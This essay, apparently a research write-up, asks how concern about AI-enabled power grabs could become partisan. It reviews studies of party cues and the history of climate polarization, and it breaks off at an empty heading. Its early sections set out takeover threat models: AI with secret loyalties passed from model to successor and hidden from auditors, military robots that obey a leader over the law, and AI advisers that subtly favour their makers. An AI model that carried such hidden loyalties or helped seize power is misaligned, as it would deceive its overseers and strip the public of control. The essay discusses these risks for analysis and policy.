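# Keeping warnings about AI and concentrated power from becoming partisan

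## The fear that AI will concentrate power, and how an issue becomes partisan

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future, however it gained that power. Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could bring this about. One way is an AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take control of a government or another powerful institution without legitimate consent. A power grab need not result in extreme concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions. Whoever seized even the strongest government would therefore still need more power to reach that state.

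The field is small (80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it), and its subject is politically awkward. A warning about power grabs implies that somebody might attempt one, and the obvious candidates hold high office or run large companies. Voters may come to see the warning as an attack on one party. Political scientists have studied how other issues become partisan, mostly in the United States, where two parties win nearly all the votes. Their findings may apply less well to countries with many parties.

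### Why rulers have needed other people

Heads of state have always had to keep a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, since any of them might join a coup. Stead and Hobbs add in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that company leaders similarly depend on boards and executives. Ordinary people have had leverage too, because economies need their labour, armies need them as soldiers and governments need their cooperation to enforce the law.

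This dependence is a problem for dictators because the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to seize power. Dictators have therefore tended to appoint loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes this trade-off in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) and gives examples of governments that hope to escape it. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

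Rulers' dependence on other people also helps protect democracies from coups. More than 200 coups succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, yet mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this fact. The research group Forethought published the paper in April 2025, and it is the fullest statement of the worry that AI will concentrate power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, a would-be ruler would no longer have to persuade any of those people. A general strike would not stop an economy that ran without workers. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots, which was far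 beyond anything available when it was written.

### How a small group could take control

The most direct route to concentrated power is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, trained to put that person's orders first. Davidson and his co-authors sketch how an army might end up with such systems without anyone planning a coup. As tension with a rival rises, officials hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for the robots to obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. Clearer instructions would help only so far, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and robots that stop to resolve the question would be of little use to an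 army.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that bought it while working for someone else. The paper argues that the most likely culprit is a company executive. He would first replace human engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to build a successor that is secretly loyal to him. Each model would build the next in the same way, until the armed forces bought one, tested it and found nothing wrong. In 2025 this was still very difficult. Developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and the work took enough people that somebody would probably have noticed. The paper acknowledges that detection will improve too, but warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

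Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems is dangerous even if no army ever fields an autonomous weapon. A few people who alone could use superhuman tools for hacking, weapons design or political strategy might build a drone force in secret. They might also take a slower and more familiar path, winning elections by landslides, prosecuting opponents selectively and finding loopholes in a constitution. If everyone had the same tools, rivals could hold one another in check, so the danger depends heavily on how far ahead the leader gets. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, within a few months of each other as of June 2026. That is less reassuring than it seems. Davidson et al. argue that once AI systems do most AI research, a few months could amount to an enormous lead, and an executive could demand unmonitored access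 that the company's own staff lack.

80,000 Hours describes two further ways AI could concentrate power without a coup. One is economic. Elected governments serve their citizens partly because they ought to and partly because healthy, contented people work and pay taxes. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the second reason would vanish, and elections might be too infrequent to make up for it. In a more extreme version, a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI grows faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. The other way involves information. Powerful actors might keep AI development secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. People might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, or legislators might face persuasion campaigns tailored to each of them. 80,000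 Hours calls this the least studied of the dynamics and doubts that it would be enough to concentrate power by itself, but it would make it harder for people to notice the others and organise against them.

Gunitsky, who has written on the subject with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that a ruler can stop depending on people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. He replaces a large group of unreliable servants with a small group he understands even less. Those engineers decide which alerts reach him, and in a crisis they could delay the alerts. Consistent with this, the Kremlin offered technology workers subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service when they began leaving Russia in 2022. Most autocracies also cannot build frontier systems (the most capable ones of the day) and must rent them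 from foreign companies.

The objection is a good one for AI that needs human maintenance. But Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that maintains and improves itself, and Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future. Their disagreement is largely about how long AI will need people to run it, and political science cannot answer that.

### One author's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by Forethought in November 2026, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, meaning that they can choose civilisation's long-run direction and no one can remove them. Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the total. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only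 company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures depend on large assumptions. Torges assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If those two conditions together have a 50% chance, the total from the same routes falls from 23% to roughly 12%. Torges also assumes a probability of about 70% that some country gains a decisive advantage over all the others, and says that a different figure could change the total significantly.

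Torges based his numbers on guesswork. He set a range for each route using his gut estimates and a simple model that also takes gut estimates as inputs, then added up the midpoints of the ranges. The range for the autocratic route alone runs from 2% to 10%. He also leaves out scenarios in which power concentrates without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people lose influence bit by bit as economies and states stop depending on them.

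The 23% is therefore one informed person's opinion, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding. The ranking of the routes is more useful because readers can check the reason for it, which is that governments, unlike companies, have armies. The ranking also shows the political problem, because if most of the danger involves heads of government, then in a democracy most of it involves party leaders.

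### Coding, sorting and the partisan gap

Three terms describe what can happen to a concern once it enters party politics. *Partisan coding* occurs when the public associates a concern with one party, so that holding it signals which side a person is on. *Partisan sorting* occurs when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. The *partisan gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of one party's supporters who give a particular answer to a question and the share of the other party's supporters who give that answer.

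Sorting can happen without changing the overall spread of opinion. Suppose a pollster asks 100 voters, 50 in Party A and 50 in Party B, whether they favour a law against AI-enabled power grabs.

| | Party A in favour | Party B in favour | All voters in favour | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 | 0 points |
| After sorting | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 | 40 points |

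A pollster who published only the total would report no change, even though a majority of one party and only a minority of the other now support the law. More than one kind of change could have produced this table. Ten opponents in Party A might have come to support the law while ten supporters in Party B turned against it. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind about the law, and ten of its supporters moved from Party B to Party A while ten of its opponents moved from Party A to Party B.

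The political scientist Morris Fiorina thinks something like this has happened to American politics in general. He argues in the Hoover Institution's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared, while the public as a whole has not moved towards the extremes. Others dispute the second claim. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, uses survey data to argue that Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. The arithmetic shows only that sorting and polarization can occur separately.

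Sorting also makes it easier to guess people's party from their opinion of the law. Before sorting, a supporter of the law was equally likely to belong to either party. Afterwards, two in three supporters belong to Party A (40 of 60) and three in four opponents belong to Party B (30 of 40). The issue has become coded once people start guessing a speaker's party in this way.

Coding can also come before a gap between the parties' voters. If a few well-known politicians from Party A take up the law, the public may start to think of it as Party A's cause while the gap is still close to zero. And a gap can open without anyone treating the opinion as a sign of party loyalty, for example because one party's supporters are older. A small gap in this year's polls on AI is therefore weak evidence that the concern is free of coding, and weaker evidence that it will stay that way.

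### Why the remedies need both parties

Many causes have made progress while identified with one party, but this is harder for protections against power grabs. Davidson and his co-authors want rules that bar government AI from advancing partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to share what they know about their systems' capabilities with legislators from all major parties. Rules like these restrict the governing party most, because it runs the army and the agencies, and governments change hands, so each party will sooner or later be restricted by them.

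The paper treats this as an opportunity. Even powerful leaders have reason to want protection against a coup by somebody else if they judge the rules from behind the philosophers' "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy under them. But the argument appeals only to people who are unsure whom the rules will bind. If both parties come to see the rules as a weapon against Party B, then Party B has a reason to repeal them when it takes office, and Party A has an excuse to relax them when its own leader is in charge. The paper accepts that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the safeguards, and it relies partly on a coalition of other actors strong enough to defend them. In a two-party legislature where the leader's party has the majority, that coalition has to include some members of the leader's own party.

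Adopting only half of the protections might even be worse than adopting none. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A country that adopted only the safeguards one party liked could shift the danger from the companies to the government, or the other way around.

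## How party leaders' signals move voters' opinions

Few voters have time to study a bill, so most take hints from people they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or prominent commentator about which position their side holds. It need not include an argument. Supporters who see a headline that their party leader backs a bill learn where people like them stand.

John Zaller gave the best-known account of how cues work in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), a book about the United States. His Receive-Accept-Sample model has three steps. People first receive a message or miss it, then accept or reject what they receive. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever comes to mind, which is a sample of everything they have accepted. The first two steps explain why supporters of different parties move apart, and why some move sooner than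 others.

### Why attentive voters divide first

Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, writes the core of the model as an equation:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at rejecting the ones that conflict with their values. Rejecting a message for that reason requires noticing the conflict, and Zaller thought that people mostly learn of it from cues, which attentive people are more likely to pick up.

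Suppose Party A's leaders support the imaginary law against AI-enabled power grabs and Party B's leaders oppose it. In Zaller's own illustration, an attentive person has a 90% chance of receiving a message and an inattentive person has a 10% chance. Suppose also, for illustration, that attentive voters accept 80% of the messages they hear from their own leaders and 10% of those from the other party's leaders. Inattentive voters often miss who is speaking, so suppose they accept 50% of messages from their own leaders and 40% from the other party's.

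| Voter | Chance that Party A's message moves them towards the law | Chance that Party B's message moves them against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, Party A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Inattentive, Party A | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Inattentive, Party B | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Attentive, Party B | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Party A's leaders win over 72 of every 100 attentive voters in their own party and 9 of every 100 in the other. Among inattentive voters, the figures are 5 and 4. If most of the public is inattentive, a poll of everyone would show a small partisan gap, even though people who follow the news would already be divided by party.

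Inattentive voters can become as divided by party as attentive voters, but more publicity alone is not enough. Suppose the argument over the law gets so much publicity that their chance of hearing each message rises to 0.8. Party A's message then moves 40 of every 100 inattentive voters in Party A and 32 of every 100 in Party B, which is still a small gap. If they also learn from partisan coding which side the message comes from, and accept it at the same rates as attentive voters, the figures become 64 and 8.

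If the leaders of both parties endorsed the law, attentive voters in both would have the same 0.72 chance of moving towards it. Attentive voters are the quickest to unite when leaders agree, as well as the quickest to divide when they disagree. American opinion on the Vietnam War went through both phases. In 1964 the Senate authorised military force by 88 votes to 2, and the war had mainstream support. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while the best-informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012) argues in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that this pattern is difficult to explain if liberals were just reasoning to a conclusion. It makes sense if the prominent pro-war message reached both groups and the new anti-war message reached only the best informed.

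More recent surveys also fit the model. Zaller looked at eight issues, including taxes, abortion, Iraq and handguns, in a 2008 survey of registered voters and found the parties furthest apart among the best informed. Opinions on issues with little logical connection also went together. Among the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured government action on global warming, against 11% of the rest. In 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. By 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more worried. The difference was again largest among the best informed. Worry about presidents abusing their power could shift between the parties in the same way.

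### Two challenges to the model

Zaller acknowledges that surveys taken at one moment cannot show that messages caused the split. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, ran a more direct test on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers spoke to 3,609 voters, about 80 on each day of the campaign. As the model predicts, 65% of the most aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

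The evidence for the model's second step was weaker. Among people who knew the parties' positions, attentive voters were no better than others at matching their opinion to their party and values. Voters inclined to oppose the agreement turned sharply against it during the campaign, whether or not they knew much about politics. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce campaign, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect them to their own values. They also object that the model is hard to refute, because its predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, and a researcher can always decide afterwards that the message was the kind that fits the result.

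The result changes the explanation more than the prediction, which is still that attentive partisans would divide first. Even if inattentive voters accepted messages at the same rates as attentive ones, their own leaders would move only 8 in 100 of them, because only 10 in 100 would hear the message and 80% of those would accept it (0.1 × 0.8).

Enns questions whether the attention people pay to politics affects how their opinions change. Suppose 20 liberal and 10 conservative messages about an issue are in circulation. An attentive person receives about 27 of them and an inattentive person about 3, but two-thirds are liberal in both cases. If people respond to the balance of the messages they hear and not the number, both should change their minds together. Enns found this pattern in opinions on Vietnam and defence spending, where the most and least informed Americans moved at the same time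 and in the same direction.

His finding is a good reason not to assume that inattentive voters are unreachable. It is weaker evidence about how party supporters respond, because he compared people by education and knowledge. The average opinions of well-informed and poorly informed people can change together while Democrats and Republicans within each group move further apart.

### What happens when researchers supply the cue

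In an experiment, the researcher decides who hears which cue, so a difference between the groups must come from the cue. For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave American students a fake newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and help with housing. The other was harsher than any real one, paying $250 a month and cutting families off for life after 18 months. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

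In the first study, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with strong feelings about welfare rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives' ratings differed by 2.8 points depending on the party's position. The plan's generosity had no detectable effect on either group's ratings. Two further studies added people who saw the plans without being told any party's position.

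| Students | Rating of generous plan | Rating of harsh plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party information | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, when Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party information | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, when Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Without the party cue, the students preferred the plan that suited their ideology. The cue reversed that preference among both liberals and conservatives. In the conservative study, students who knew the parties' positions remembered as many details of the plans as those who did not, which suggests they had not skimmed the article. Yet the students believed they had decided based on the details. In the first study, they rated the influence of the details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of their party at 3.25. Asking people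 whether their party influenced their view is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

Cohen's effects are unusually large, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. He used very small samples, picked students from the ends of the political spectrum, and invented the parties' positions. Most of the reports also quoted politicians making arguments, so the students were responding to more than a bare endorsement. When Cohen removed the quotations and told 29 liberals only what share of each party supported the generous plan, Democratic opposition lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07, about the middle of the scale.

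Party leaders seldom take positions on both sides of the ideological divide, but Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative policy statements, so researchers could test whether voters would follow a real leader in either direction. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, showed people some of these statements and found that many Republicans moved towards Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. The most responsive were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

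That last group's response seems to contradict Zaller, who expected inattentive people to move least. But an experiment shows everyone the message, so nearly everyone receives it and only acceptance varies. In ordinary life, someone who knows little about politics might never have heard of Trump's statement. Once they do hear it, they have less reason to notice that a liberal policy doesn't fit the rest of the party's platform.

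Caring about an issue only partly protects voters from being swayed by their party's leader. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* builds on the same design and finds that Republicans were less willing to follow Trump to a liberal position on issues that mattered to them personally. But when he took the party's usual position, those who cared most followed him most. Strong feelings about an issue may therefore make voters less willing to follow their leader to a new position, but deepen the partisan divide once the party's position is settled.

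Party leaders' signals also seem to move voters' opinions outside the United States. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two welfare reforms in Finland, which has many parties. Voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms that their own parties had started.

### Cues from the other side

An out-party cue, meaning an elite cue from the other party, can push people away from the endorsed position. Nicholson tested this in *Polarizing Cues* (2012) with survey experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign, using endorsements by Barack Obama and John McCain. Their endorsements did not win over their own parties' supporters but turned the other party's supporters against the policy. In an experiment with President Bush, his backing likewise failed to win over Republicans and turned Democrats against the policy.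 Party labels alone had less of this effect than named politicians.

Nicholson's results conflict with Cohen's and with Barber and Pope's on whether leaders can persuade their own side. The answer most likely depends on the leader and the issue. Nicholson also adds a third possible response to the basic model. Voters in the example above either accepted a message or kept their view, but some may move the opposite way. Suppose that 90% of attentive Party B voters hear that Party A's leader supports the law, and 30% of those who hear it turn against the law for that reason. The law then loses 27 of every 100 attentive Party B voters (0.9 × 0.3), so an endorsement from one side can make an issue partisan before the other side's politicians have said anything about it.

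### When arguments still work

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) tested whether good arguments can compete with party cues. The study covered oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. Participants read strong or weak arguments on each side. Some were also told that the two parties were far apart on the issue, and others that the parties disagreed less sharply. According to the summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), people followed their party only when told that the parties were far apart. They also judged the arguments for their party's side to be stronger in that case. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the parties were less sharply divided.

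This suggests that politicians can disagree somewhat about a concern without drawing it into party conflict. A party can lean one way and its supporters can still listen to opposing arguments, as long as the parties do not appear sharply divided. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, likewise found that how far people reasoned as partisans about an American energy law depended partly on whether it had support from both parties.

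A larger experiment gives more reason to think that arguments can persuade partisans. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. They told some participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position changed these participants' opinions, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked just as well on them as on everyone else. Participants seem to have treated the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of information and added them together.

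The later result is hard to reconcile with the 2013 study, in which polarization made good arguments less effective. It deserves more weight as a general rule because it covers 24 issues, while the 2013 study covers two. But the experiments varied slightly different things. Knowing that the two parties are bitterly divided over an issue may still make good arguments less effective, even if knowing that one leader disagrees does not.

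Coppock (2016) reached a similar conclusion about persuasion from 20 survey experiments, some of them on nationally representative samples. People of every ideology moved slightly in the direction of the information they received, and in most cases the change lasted at least 10 days. One good article is therefore unlikely to outweigh a president's influence, but arguments can still shift the views of the other party's voters a little.

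Researchers have also tried to weaken the influence of party cues. The most obvious method, asking people to think harder, does not seem to help. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about the policy reduced party influence but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. Bolsen and his co-authors had found something similar in their energy law study, where asking people to justify their opinions of the law left those opinions about the same as without a prompt.

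The students in Cohen's study had detailed information about the welfare plans and still followed their party, so providing details does not fully prevent people from following party cues. But someone who knows what a law would do can judge it by more than who supports it. That is a reason to explain which powers an AI law would limit before explaining who supports it.

### How deep the borrowed opinions go

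Experiments last only a few minutes, so to see whether leaders change minds in real campaigns, researchers use panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly and can show who changed position first. Lenz used these surveys in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), and Zaller calls the results perhaps the most ironclad evidence yet that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues.

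Lenz also found that the new opinions had little effect on how people voted. As Zaller puts it, partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He notes that the finding rests on a few cases over short periods, and that people may come to care more about their party's agenda over time. If the finding holds, voters who support a limit on presidential power because their president supports it are unlikely to punish him for dropping it. Their support would then do little to protect the limit from the person it is supposed to bind, though a poll would count them among its supporters.

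People hold some opinions more firmly. In one American panel, attitudes on abortion were nearly as stable between 1982 and 1997 as party loyalty, with a correlation between the two dates of 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party loyalty. Only nine of the 935 people had no opinion on abortion in 1982. As the parties took opposite sides on abortion, well-informed people who cared little about it tended to adopt their party's view, while some of those who cared a lot changed parties instead.

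Abortion also shows that party leaders do not always start the process. In his 1992 book, Zaller imagined experts supplying parties with new ideas, but twenty years later he gave much more credit to activists. Feminists won a place in the Democratic coalition despite resistance from some union and civil-rights leaders. The Republican Party of the 1960s had little interest in restricting abortion until religious conservatives became active in choosing its candidates. The parties offered voters a clear choice and clear cues only after that.

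Leaders also choose positions partly by anticipating what voters will punish later. President Kennedy doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam but believed he would lose the next election if he gave it up to the communists. If leaders partly follow voters in this way, their cues have less independent influence on opinion than the experiments suggest.

### Which issues are most vulnerable

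In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2023), Tappin ran an experiment across 34 American policy issues, reanalysed earlier data, and found that the effect of a party cue varied widely from issue to issue. An average effect, or a striking result on welfare, is therefore a poor guide to how cues would affect opinion on a new issue. The reasons for the variation are less certain, but the studies suggest that a few conditions matter.

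Novelty is one condition that makes party cues more effective. People who have held a view on abortion for decades are hard to move, but someone with no opinion can adopt the party's without giving one up. Cohen expected cues to work best when people could interpret a policy in more than one way and when their party's values seemed relevant to it. In his fourth study, the cue changed what students assumed the welfare plan would do and which moral values they saw in it. Such changes are easier to produce when nobody has seen the proposal in operation.

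Cues are more useful as shortcuts when an issue is complex. *Who Gets to Come In* (Afzal and Omosun, 2025) cites Gilens and Murakawa's finding that cues are more likely to work on complex issues and among people with little political knowledge. The Canadian trade agreement was new and technical, and opinion on it moved a long way in seven weeks.

Rules against AI-enabled power grabs meet both conditions. Few voters have had a reason to form a view on whose orders a military AI system should obey, and working out the answer takes some knowledge of constitutional law and AI. But almost everyone has a view of the president.

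The studies above are about subjects such as welfare, immigration and oil drilling, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. Testing messages about AI on chatbots instead of voters would be cheap, but it looks unreliable. Pate and her co-authors ran four earlier studies of political reasoning on ten language models, most of them small or older, and no model's answers correlated strongly with the human participants' answers.

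Visible disagreement between leaders is the remaining condition, and the only one that politicians and campaigners can do much about. If leaders of both parties endorse a law early, attentive voters on each side would have a reason to accept it. If one prominent politician adopts it first, voters who oppose that politician may reject it before they learn what it says, and an endorsement from their own side would then have to change their minds.

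## How climate change became a partisan issue

Global warming now divides American voters more than almost any other issue. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in March 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought that pollution from human activities was the main cause of rising temperatures, a gap of 62 points. When Gallup began asking in 2001, the figures were 72% and 52%.

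Democratic and Republican voters hardly differed on the environment in the late 1980s. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024), a post for the research group AI Impacts, traces the change using the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether the government spends too little on the environment. In the later 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say it spent too little. Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. It reopened in the 1990s because Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same.

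### From Reagan to Kyoto

Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation, but he backed the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988. His administration also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. In Britain, the Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher warned the United Nations about global warming in 1989.

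Al Gore, a Democrat, knew more about climate change than any other American politician. He had studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to work on global warming, and in the early 1980s he led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Most voters heard little about the subject until the summer of 1988, when the country had its worst drought in 50 years and James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told Congress he was 99% certain a warming trend was under way. Environmental groups that had given the subject little attention then made it one of their main issues, partly because it gave campaigners for forests, clean air and energy saving a common cause.

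Fossil fuel producers and manufacturers organised against climate action almost at once, setting up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. By the time it closed in 2001, it had spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Members of President George H. W. Bush's administration also spoke out against a climate treaty in 1989, as Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser recount in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (2000). But the parties had not yet taken opposite sides. Bush supported the United Nations climate convention of 1992, and the Senate approved it without recording how each senator voted.

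That year Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and environmental organisations that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed them. In 1993 the new administration proposed a tax on energy. It was poorly designed for addressing climate change, because it exempted solar and wind power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which also burn no fossil fuel. Industries asked for exemptions, and each one Clinton granted encouraged more requests. He eventually settled for a small tax on petrol. Supporting the energy tax helped unseat some members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Voters were also angry about gun control, among other things, so it is hard to say how much the tax contributed.

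The new majority attacked climate science directly. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, describe Republican leaders in Congress disparaging mainstream research and promoting a handful of scientists who disputed it. Conservative think tanks supplied much of the material. A major one first published a sceptical document in 1991, but only a few such publications appeared each year, most of them from a single institute, until output jumped in 1996 and 1997. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported in 1995 that human activity was a likely cause of the warming, so the parties were dividing over climate change as scientists moved towards agreement.

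In July 1997 the Senate voted unanimously not to support any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto that December to rescue the negotiations, which ended in such a treaty. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

### What two months of argument did to opinion

Before the Kyoto meeting, Clinton and Gore campaigned to persuade the public that warming was real and needed a treaty. The campaign began with a televised White House conference on 6 October 1997. Krosnick and his co-authors interviewed 688 adults in the weeks before the conference and asked 725 others the same questions after the treaty was signed. They counted 12 television stories on global warming in the three months before October and 224 in the three months after.

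| | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Partisan gap, before and after | All adults, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 points | 77%, 79% |
| The world will warm in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 points | 74%, 75% |
| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 points | 88%, 91% |

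The gap between strong partisans more than doubled on every question in the table, although anyone who looked only at the last column would have concluded that the campaign had little effect. The share of Democrats who believed the world had already been warming rose 14 points, while the share of Republicans did not change. Almost all the change in beliefs about future warming was among Republicans, who became 11 points less likely to expect it.

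The individual numbers are not very reliable, because strong partisans were only part of samples of about 700, each survey interviewed different people, and Krosnick and colleagues chose these questions as examples. The direction is more believable, because later surveys found the same separation on a larger scale.

Zaller's model predicts that attentive voters will divide first. But *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article by the same researchers in the magazine Resources, reported that the split had opened mainly among strong partisans who said they knew little about the subject. Their gap on whether the world had been warming grew from 1 point to 20, while the gap among those who said they knew a moderate amount or a lot grew only from 9 to 11. This seems to contradict Zaller, but the better-informed group was already further apart in September, as it would be if it had started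 dividing earlier. And strong partisans who know little about climate may still recognise Clinton and Gore, so once the story was on television every other night, they could hardly miss which side the president was on.

### How the gap grew after 2000

Climate change played little part in the 2000 election, even though Gore was the Democratic candidate. George W. Bush won and announced that the United States would not carry out the Kyoto Protocol. McCright and Dunlap used ten annual Gallup polls, each of at least 1,000 adults, to track opinion over the next decade. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, and the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. The gap still widened after the researchers accounted for age, income, race, religion and several other characteristics.

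Republicans account for about two-thirds of the increase. Their figure was still 46% in March 2007, and 17 of the 20 points they lost over the decade came in the next three years. In those years the country elected Barack Obama, who wanted to limit emissions, and conservative groups and industry campaigned harder in response. The recession may also have had some effect, since belief dipped among Democrats too between 2008 and 2009. But by 2010 Democrats were back at their 2007 level, while belief among Republicans had kept falling. The polls cannot show how much of that fall came from moderates leaving the party.

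The gap between the parties was wider among people with more education. Among people without a college degree, Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to say that warming had begun. Among graduates, the gap was 34 points. It was 42 points among people who said they understood the issue very well, because Republicans in that group were less likely than other Republicans to believe in warming. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) found something similar in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. People came to agree with their party on warming only as they acquired information and learned where party leaders stood. This is discouraging for campaigners who assume that sceptics simply need more facts. But it doesn't mean that facts cause scepticism, because people who follow the issue closely also hear more from their own side's politicians.

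Since 2010 the gap has grown for the opposite reason. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 28% of Republicans said that the effects of warming had begun, almost the same as in 2010, while the Democratic figure had risen from 70% to 82%. Levels of worry have changed in both parties. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal about climate change averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since. The Republican share averaged 15% in the earlier period and fell to a record low of 6% in 2026.

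Republicans' answers to other questions are less stark. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from the same month in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Yet 48% of Republicans under 30 thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Among all adults, the share who blame human activity has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016.

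### Whether Democratic leaders drove Republicans away

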